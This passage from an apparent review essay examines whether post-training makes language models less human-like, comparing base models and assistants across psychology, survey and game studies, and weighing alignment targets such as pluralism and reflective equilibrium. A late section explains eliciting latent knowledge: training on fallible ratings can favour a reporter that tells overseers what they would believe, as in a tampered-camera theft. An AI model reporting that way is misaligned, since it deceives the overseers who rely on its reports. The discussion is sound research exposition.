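Ziems and colleagues describe a person to a base model, such as a rural Bangladeshi woman with a primary education, and record the probabilities the model gives to her possible answers. A different description produces different probabilities, so these tests of base models don't record the model's own judgment. Falling error therefore means that larger models adapt better to the person described, but it doesn't show what they would answer without a description.

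An assistant model's forecast of people's answers can differ from the answers it chooses. When Hu and colleagues scored tuned models on their option probabilities instead of their stated percentages, every model tested scored much lower, and many fell far below zero. The prompt still told the models to answer as members of a group, so these probabilities did not quite reflect the models' own opinions.

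A model's own tendencies may also distort its forecasts. When predicting how people answer questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than a guess that splits people evenly among the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that training assistants to avoid such attitudes also makes them worse at predicting people who hold those attitudes. The effect isn't universal, since GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall score.

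## What does training a model to be an assistant do to its human-likeness?

Most researchers who compare language models with people test assistants, because assistants follow instructions and are easy to obtain. If post-training changes how human-like a model is, it can hide an effect of size or produce a false one. The clearest way to measure that change is to compare a base model with the assistant its developer made from it, since the two have the same number of parameters and pretraining.

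### Twenty-six million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They invited researchers to contribute data from behavioural experiments and assembled Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. The dataset is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101 and covers a wider range of experiments, ages and countries.

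Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. One participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and accepts "bloodshed", but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to the response the person gave. Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model does well by predicting people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

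Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version with post-training. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added training on images. Putting the plain-text transcripts in the chat format that assistants normally use made the assistants' predictions worse, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference. However, the method gives reasoning models no room to reason before each prediction, so they might do better in normal use.

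The gap appeared in every type of experiment. According to The Decoder, it averaged 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because pretraining makes them models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct methods. The second suggestion fits the bat-and-ball results, in which newer assistants stopped giving the tempting answer.

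Base Qwen models predicted people better with each generation. The gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions also grew, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap would grow even if assistants stayed the same while base models improved, so it alone doesn't show that newer assistants are less human-like than older ones.

### What a small effect means

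All these effects are small by the usual conventions. Here d is the difference between the assistant's and the base model's average losses, divided by the spread of the losses and averaged over the experiments. If the losses have roughly a normal distribution, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen loss from the assistant is higher than one from the base model 53% of the time, and a d of 0.16 means 54.5%, where 50% would mean no difference. A base model can still have a lower average loss in nearly every comparison when the effects are this small, because the spread is wide. Some responses are far easier to predict than others, whichever model makes the prediction.

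If the losses in an experiment have a standard deviation of 0.5, a d of 0.11 is a difference of 0.055. Where the base model gives a person's answer a probability of 0.60, the assistant then typically gives it about 0.57. This gap is small for a single prediction, but the probability ratios multiply across responses, so over a session of 100 the base model would give the whole sequence a probability about 245 times higher (e^5.5). The choice of model therefore matters little for guessing one person's next answer, but it can matter a good deal for deciding which model better describes people's behavior in an experiment.

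Describing the participant didn't help either kind of model much. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses to the prompt, the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. It was just as small in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

### More than lost randomness

An assistant might do worse only because its probabilities are too extreme. If people split 70/30 between two options, a model that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.93, although both models rank the same option first and match 70% of people's choices.

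To check this explanation, Binz and colleagues measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options. If sharpening were the only cause, accuracy would have stayed the same, because sharpening a model's probabilities doesn't change which option it ranks first. Accuracy fell, so post-training must also have changed which options the models ranked first. To estimate how much of the gap comes from each cause, researchers could flatten each assistant's probabilities with its best-fitting temperature before comparing it with the base model.

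Other evidence shows that the loss of randomness is real. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. In their test of drawing answers from stated distributions, OLMo 2 was the family in which the error grew at each stage of post-training. These are its average total variation distances from the targets:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from target |
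|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Extra training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code missed the targets by 0.168, slightly less than the original base model's 0.203.

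### Preferred answers and typical answers

Part of the explanation is that people don't always give the answers they would like to get. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, worked out what follows from this. In the standard form of preference training, a model earns a reward r(y) for answer y and pays a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from its starting probabilities π₀(y). The best it can do is to give each answer the probability

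π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose people split 60/40 on a dilemma and a model starts with the same split. If raters prefer the majority answer and training triples its weight, the weights become 180 and 40, so the model now splits 82/18. If raters prefer the minority answer and training triples that weight instead, the model splits 33/67. The model stays at 60/40 only if both answers get the same reward.

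Training could move a model that starts out unlike people closer to them. To match them exactly, the model would need a reward equal to β ln[p(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, where p(y) is the share of people who give answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raters' preferences would therefore have to reflect exactly how the starting model differs from people. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in three datasets of human preferences.

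They also tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using answers that people had written and voted on on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For both models and both sites, training that gave popular answers more weight made unseen human answers less probable than training that weighted all answers equally. Favouring unpopular answers had the same effect, and so did random weights in all 40 runs that used them. Machine-written training text can't be the cause, because people wrote all the answers. But this is only indirect evidence about ratings of penguins or crash dilemmas, because the models had already been post-trained and the answers were explanations rather than quick judgments.

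Training on human behaviour makes models more human-like, as we would expect if the trouble lies in what post-training rewards. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, on experiments in Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Its predictions were better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, though the uncertainty is large. Centaur's low score on SimBench shows that the gain doesn't extend to every kind of question. Yuan and colleagues found that training on human answers, weighted equally, made a model's answers harder to tell from people's, even on the site it hadn't learned from.

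### Fewer kinds of people

An average typicality rating for penguins can hide differences in people's ideas of what a penguin is. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether models reproduce such differences, which the paper calls conceptual diversity.

One of their tests used earlier data in which people chose, twice, the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". One person's two choices differed less than two people's choices did. This shows that people have different associations, because the differences would be equal if everyone had the same associations and was merely unsure. Murthy and colleagues turned this gap into a score, which averages 15.8 for people.

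They then simulated 150 participants with each of several 7-billion-parameter models, either by making the output more random or by varying the prompt. No model reached the human score. Models trained on preferences scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without that training. That difference is small next to 15.8, so most of the shortfall must have existed before the preference training.

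The other test asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for AI models by about 0.08, though a pair of Gemma models was an exception in some conditions. The AI models generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

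Almost all of these comparisons set an instruction-tuned model against one with further preference training. The only true base model gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues had to leave it out. Their results therefore describe the effect of the last stage of post-training, and earlier stages may have removed more of the variety.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B, which each answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups with similar wording, and the assistant's fell into 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Because the groups depend on shared word pairs, some of this difference is in phrasing rather than in what the answers claim.

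### Playing once and playing repeatedly

Post-training can also improve predictions of people's choices. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developers. Its main data were 10,050 decisions in games with several rounds, in which people split a shrinking sum of money, bought products from a seller who might lie, haggled over a price, or played games with two choices. It also used games played only once and choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

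A model won its pair if its probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices. The counts leave out pairs that rarely gave usable answers or in which neither model predicted people's choices well.

| Human choices | Base model won | Assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
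| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models beat assistants in 213 of the 235 comparisons on repeated games. They still won about five times as often as assistants when both received the same format, whether plain text or the assistant's chat format. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.36 for bargaining but only 0.11 for repeated two-choice games.

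Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training creates a *normative bias*, which shifts a model's predictions towards what people ought to do or would approve of. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave as a textbook recommends and less accurate when they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. In the one-shot games, moving towards the textbook answer also moved predictions towards people. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with this solution was 0.41 for assistants' predictions and 0.28 for base models'.

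The study correlated predictions with individual decisions in repeated games, but with the share of people who made each choice in one-shot games and lotteries. This difference could have helped the assistants. The opening round of the repeated games provides a partial check, because its results also use individual decisions. Assistants won that round by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is hard to attribute to chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

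A game's history clearly gives base models an advantage, but not necessarily because they understand grudges better. From the second round, the prompt includes the person's earlier choices, and a model trained only to continue text may be better at continuing a pattern. Psych-201 transcripts also include earlier choices, so the same explanation may apply there. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from how base models use the history, how they model the opponent or the novelty of the situation. Replacing a player's history with someone else's would show how much the models rely on that player's own pattern.

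### When feedback made GPT-3 more human-like

Some studies find that post-training makes models more human-like overall. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of the largest GPT-3 model on subject–verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of events. The versions were the original, one with instruction tuning, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version trained on feedback had the most human-like answers and errors. It also tended to be uncertain on the items where people disagreed, so it reflected human variation instead of losing it.

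*CogBench* also reports that both larger size and training on human feedback brought models' behaviour closer to people's in its seven psychology experiments. In *MoCa*, the effect was slightly better agreement with people on causal stories but worse agreement on moral ones.

The original GPT-3 may have looked less human-like partly because it was bad at answering questions. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) shows how much this can matter. For two later versions, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, differences in surprisal between paired sentences predicted people's judgments of grammaticality well, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 (negative because people accept less surprising sentences more often). But when asked the question that people had answered, both models performed near chance.

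GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 judged whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than people did, as measured against an answer key based on linguistic theory. That doesn't make them more human-like, because people don't always agree with the key. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences of this type.

When models are judged by the probabilities they assign to text, base models usually match people better on language than instruction-tuned models do. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (Tur, Kamath and Reddy, 2025) studied the order of phrases in a sentence. English speakers tend to put long phrases last, so "I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners" sounds better than "I met at the park the man". The study compared 126 people's average ratings of sentence pairs with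 the difference in log-probability that models gave to the two orders. It tested Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo on four kinds of reordering, and the base version matched people better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to help. The pattern is milder for reading times, where tuning often improved the match with people, but by less than the trend among base models would predict.

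### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the human data they use, how they get answers from models and what they ask about.

| Study | Human data | Answers drawn from models | More human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | Individual responses | Probabilities | Base models |
| Shapira and colleagues | Individual choices in repeated games | Probabilities | Base models |
| Shapira and colleagues | Average choices in one-shot games and lotteries | Probabilities | Assistants |
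| Tur and colleagues | Average ratings of word order | Probabilities | Base models, mostly |

Post-training removes variety from a model's answers, and averages hide this. *Beyond Averages* (2026) illustrates the problem with an artificial predictor that matches every human mean but shows none of the variation among people. An assistant that gives the same sensible answer every time can therefore do well on averages and badly on individual responses. Correlation also doesn't penalise overconfidence as loss does. These differences may explain why assistants did better on Shapira's lotteries while base models led in every domain of Psych-201, which includes many experiments on risky choices.

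However, assistants don't always match human averages better than base models, which were closer to people's average ratings of word order. The type of item also matters. Textbooks don't recommend one grammatical word order over another, but pretraining data contains plenty of evidence about which one people use. In a one-shot game, by contrast, the recommended choice is often the common one. SimBench found a related difference: tuning improves forecasts where people agree and worsens them where they are divided.

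Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, varied only how they got a model to predict survey results. They used 59 questions about the economy from an American survey and tested predictions for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. In one condition, the model repeatedly answered an interviewer's question as a member of the group, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's options. In the other, the model stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real results. An even split across the options scores 0.271.

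| Model | Simulated answers: base | Simulated answers: assistant | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at answering as individuals, while assistants were mostly better at stating the result. When simulating groups, assistants exaggerated the differences between them to about twice their real size, and base models understated them at about 70%. The base models' simulated answers were still not much closer to the public's than an even split across the options. On a measure that accounts for the order of the options, however, they were closer than the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

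Post-training thus seems to improve a model's ability to report what people think while making its own answers less like theirs.

### What assistants can reveal about scale

The same table shows how post-training can distort a trend with size. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the error in stated percentages fell by 0.100 for the Olmo assistants, nearly twice the drop of 0.055 for the base models. The error on simulated answers grew by 0.055 for the assistants, about twice the increase of 0.026 for the base models. A researcher who tested only the assistants would therefore overestimate how much both errors change with size in the base models. Two sizes are too few to establish either trend. The larger assistant also comes from a later release, Olmo 3.1, so its post-training may differ from the smaller one's.

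In Shapira's repeated games, the distortion from assistant training could hide an improvement with size. In bargaining, the base models' median advantage over the assistants grew by 0.14, from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. If larger base models predict people better, but by less than 0.14, the assistants would appear to get worse with size.

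A trend among assistants therefore combines two trends, one in what pretraining produces and one in how much post-training changes it. The combined trend is enough to predict how the next assistant is likely to behave, but it is weak evidence about scale itself unless the post-training was the same at every size. Even then, the same training may change a large model more than a small one. This limitation applies to the Moral Machine trend, which comes almost entirely from assistants.

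Comparing base models and assistants at every size would separate the two trends, but only for models whose base versions are public. In the survey study, Claude Opus 4.6 stated percentages more accurately than any other model, with an error of 0.142. Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't test whether its base version would give more human-like answers, because developers don't release base versions of frontier models.

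## Should a model judge as people do, or judge correctly?

When post-training makes a model's answers less like people's, the harm depends on what makes an answer right. People's judgments settle whether a sentence sounds natural, so a model that departs from them is wrong. But if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people get the ball's price wrong, and a model that gives their answer is wrong too.

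### Where the right answer comes from

For some judgments, being correct means matching people, because there is no standard apart from the people who make them. English speakers say "strong tea" and not "powerful tea", and if they switched, "powerful tea" would become the natural phrase. People also settle which photographs look alike to them and how typical a penguin is as a bird.

Other questions, like the price of the ball, have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The Müller-Lyer illusion raises both kinds of question, because we can measure whether the lines are equal but have to ask viewers whether the lines look equal.

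Moral questions are harder because philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgment correct. Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Other philosophers hold that moral judgments express people's attitudes, or depend on what a community accepts. If these other philosophers are right, no independent fact could make a model correct when it departs from people's moral judgments, though it might still be closer to what people would conclude if they thought for longer.

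In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) count an answer as *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They count it as *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree. Relying on agreement works for judging whether "strong tea" is the natural phrase, but it is risky when the answer doesn't depend on what people think, because even experts can share a mistaken expectation.

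That happened with a question about matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). IFLScience reported that most experts in the field expected the same.

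The true exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that this exponent is achievable. Several mathematicians have since proved it in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) spells out an algorithm. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower one. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 32 times as large as n².

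The experts had little evidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Earlier lower bounds showed only that the work must exceed a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which is compatible with an exponent of 2 but does not establish it. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions on the matter as coming down to "a sense of how the world should be". A model that matched the experts would have made the same mistake, and nobody could have shown that it was wrong until 2026.

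### Four targets

Developers could train a model to share people's average judgment, to predict that judgment, to be correct, or to give the answer people would reach on reflection. These four targets coincide for "strong tea" but not for the exponent ω. Suppose that in 2025 a student had asked four models, each fully meeting a different target, for the value of ω.

| Target | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|
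| Match the average expert | It is 2. |
| Be correct | It is 9/4. |
| Predict people's answers without adopting them | Most experts expect it to be 2. |
| Match what experts would judge on reflection | Nobody knows, but it is between 2 and about 2.371. |

The correct answer is the most useful, but in 2025 no human rater knew it, so no rater could have rewarded a model for giving it. The prediction of expert opinion is accurate, and it does no harm unless the student mistakes it for a fact about matrices. The reflective answer is what a careful mathematician would have said after separating a hunch from a proof, but it depends on the amount of reflection. Given unlimited time and ability, the experts would have found the proof and answered 9/4.

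### Matching the answers people give

Sorensen and colleagues object that training on human preferences usually fits a model to the "average" preference, which treats the differences between people as noise. They describe three alternatives, each a form of *pluralism*:

- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- **Overton pluralism.** The model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
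- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.

If people split 60/40 on a crash dilemma, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the majority's answer to 60% of users and the minority's to the other 40%. An Overton pluralistic model explains both answers to every user. A steerable model gives a consequentialist answer to a user who wants one.

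Distributional pluralism is the right aim for a simulated survey, but it has serious problems as an aim for an assistant, some of which Sorensen and colleagues point out themselves. If 5% of a population believes in a dangerous home remedy, a model that matches the population would recommend it to one user in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the model no longer simply matches people. Customers also expect a company's support service to give the same answer each time, and a model that matches a population's spread of answers would not.

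Developers would also have to choose a population, and it isn't clear whose opinions a model used worldwide should match. Current models aren't close to any of the obvious candidates. Sorensen and colleagues compared answers to international survey questions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. The Japanese and American publics were 0.26 apart. The closest base model was 0.33 from the Japanese public and 0.36 from the American one, so it differed from each more than they differed from each other. Post-training moved every model further away.

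*Distributional* pluralism is also purely descriptive, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes. It reproduces what people believe without judging whether they should believe it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that developers should move from distributional to Overton pluralism, and trains even a small model to present several perspectives. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), assistants' longer answers typically include a few points of view, so assistants may already do some of this. But a model that lists perspectives can create a false balance if it gives a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one. It also can't list them when it must answer in one word or steer a car whose brakes have failed.

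### Adding up preferences

Training on many people's ratings doesn't always favour the majority's choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that such training is equivalent to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4. B wins even though most raters prefer A, which would have won if C had not been an option.

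Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that makes the choice explicit. If j₁ to jₙ are the raters' scores for an answer, its value is

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary mean. As α grows, the lowest scores count for more, until only the least satisfied rater matters. Suppose three raters give one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher mean, 6.3 to 6, but the second wins 6 to 1 if only the lowest score counts. The ratings can't determine which α is fair.

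The theoretical case for adding up preferences rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

In a separate argument, Harsanyi reasoned that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give everyone's interests equal weight.

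Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a model should simply satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people often can't rank two very different goods, such as a career and a friendship, so no single utility function describes what they want. People also form their preferences from values and reasons, and adapt them to their circumstances. A girl who has never had the chance to go to school may not want to go, and a system that satisfies her preference may fail her.

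They argue that developers should instead train a system to follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option when the choice is hard. On this view, a driverless car that ignores age and status might be doing its job properly, even though the public doesn't.

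Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much current training already works this way, whatever developers call it. Raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, rather than how much they want it. Their ratings are evidence about a norm, and they can be mistaken about whether a response meets it.

Defenders of preferences reply that a system could aim for what people would want if they knew more, or learn separate preferences for separate contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept these as partial solutions, but neither helps when a person's values change, because more information can't establish whether the old or the new values should count.

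People disagree about norms as well as outcomes, so negotiation brings back the problem of combining their views, as a defender could also object. But a rule can be easier to agree on than an outcome. Drivers going to different places can still agree to keep to the same side of the road.

### What people would decide on reflection

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how people can correct their own moral intuitions. His method, described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts from *considered judgments*, which exclude those that people make when they are upset, unsure or likely to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

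In the Moral Machine, people spared the higher-status group about 65% of the time (an effect of about 0.3). Many of them presumably believe that everyone's life has equal value. They can't keep both the preference and the principle without some explanation, and if they gave up the preference, the split would become 50/50. A model that matched the public's clicks would then be further from the public's reflective view than one that ignored status. But nobody has asked the site's visitors to reconcile the two, and some might give up the principle instead.

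Later versions idealise the person who reflects. In the 1950s, the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed *ideal observer theories*, which tie what is right to the reactions of someone fully informed and impartial. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that advanced AI should aim for *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

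These ideas avoid the worst problem with matching the average, which is preserving mistakes that people would themselves disown. The drawback is a lack of data. Researchers can survey people before and after an hour of discussion, but they can't survey people who know everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to apply such abstract principles. People who start from different considered judgments may also reach different equilibria, so reflection may not produce a single answer to match.

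Reflective equilibrium gives developers a reason to want accurate predictions of ordinary judgments, because it starts from those judgments, but predictions alone aren't enough. Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents might want the right answer and make a mistake, or might simply want to say 10 cents. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but only in the first case would the person welcome a correction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result that behaviour can't distinguish people who pursue their goals imperfectly from people who systematically act against them, even with a preference for simple explanations. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that some values serve others, and that reducing them to one utility score discards this hierarchy. A model could therefore predict every choice a person makes without identifying which ones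 the person would take back.

### What is true, or what people would believe?

A model that predicts human judgments is safe to consult as long as it keeps those predictions separate from its answers about the world. A model trained on human ratings may not do this. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond.

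The system considers many plans and predicts what a camera in the vault will show under each one. People approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have computed that the camera would stop showing the real room. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

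An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and to train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A **direct translator** takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. It gives the answer that a person *should* believe.
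- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. It gives the answer that a person *would* believe.

Suppose people label 1,000 training videos and get all of them right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so training doesn't favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. Now suppose the people are fooled by 20 of the videos. The direct translator matches 980 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. The two behave differently only when people can't tell what happened, which is when they most need the truth.

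Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the answer that the model's own beliefs make most probable. If Y is the fact in question and o is what the model observes, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

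where the probabilities are the model's own. Honesty is the more attainable standard. A model in 2025 that had read the experts' opinions and considered 2 the most probable exponent would have been honest to answer 2, though not truthful.

Their main result concerns a training method that selects models only by their behaviour and does not favour any one of several models that perform equally well. Even if every rating in training is correct, such a method may produce a simulator of the raters instead of an honest model if the raters would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. If the raters make mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that is optimal for the training objective simulates the raters in every situation.

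The theorems show what can happen, but not how often. Real models are never optimal in every situation, and the way networks learn may favour one reporter over the other. The main result also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal activity, which may be needed because simpler remedies tend to have loopholes. For example, one proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator's answers would respond to hidden changes in the vault. But a human simulator could vary its answers without revealing those changes, by using the system's hidden state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers that all fit the video.

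Scaling could favor either a direct translator or a human simulator. Larger models know more about the world, which gives a direct translator more to report. They also predict people's survey answers better, which should make a human simulator easier to build. The misconceptions that larger GPT-3 models repeated on TruthfulQA resemble a human simulator's answers, though those models learned them from text rather than from ratings.

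Outputs alone may also not show which standard a model follows in more ordinary work. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's values when making decisions for it. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they followed those values to very different degrees.

### Do human-like representations help a system learn values?

A model could organise the world as people do without giving the same answers, and this might help it learn what they care about. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that is penalised for stealing candy. Its owner would want it to learn from this that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to try each one.

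How far the penalty spreads depends on which actions the robot treats as similar. In the simplest case, with one scored action, the predicted score for a new action is the old score multiplied by the similarity of the two. If candy theft scores −10 and the robot gives candy theft and wallet theft a similarity of 0.8, it predicts −8 for taking a wallet. With a similarity of 0.1 it predicts −1, and might take the wallet. With many scored actions, the prediction is

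ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y contains the scores so far, K the similarities among the scored actions, and K* the similarities between scored and new actions. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues show that predictions get worse as the robot's similarities depart from people's, and that errors in K* do more damage than errors in K.

They then tested this with human data:

1. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break from remote work to stretch.
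2. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, such as morality or fairness, with 20 people for each.
3. Twenty language models supplied their own similarities. The rank correlation with people's similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest.
4. A simple learning program used one model's similarities to learn the human scores for 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it chose one action from a random set and saw a score close to the human average.
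5. The program then chose among the other 25 actions with no further feedback.

The table gives the rank correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and the average score of the actions the program chose.

| Quality | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
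| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Programs with more human-like similarities did better on new actions for every quality except difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. The effect on safety during learning was less clear. For morality, programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions that people scored below 50 (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were just below the cutoff, and that these programs chose far fewer severely bad actions.

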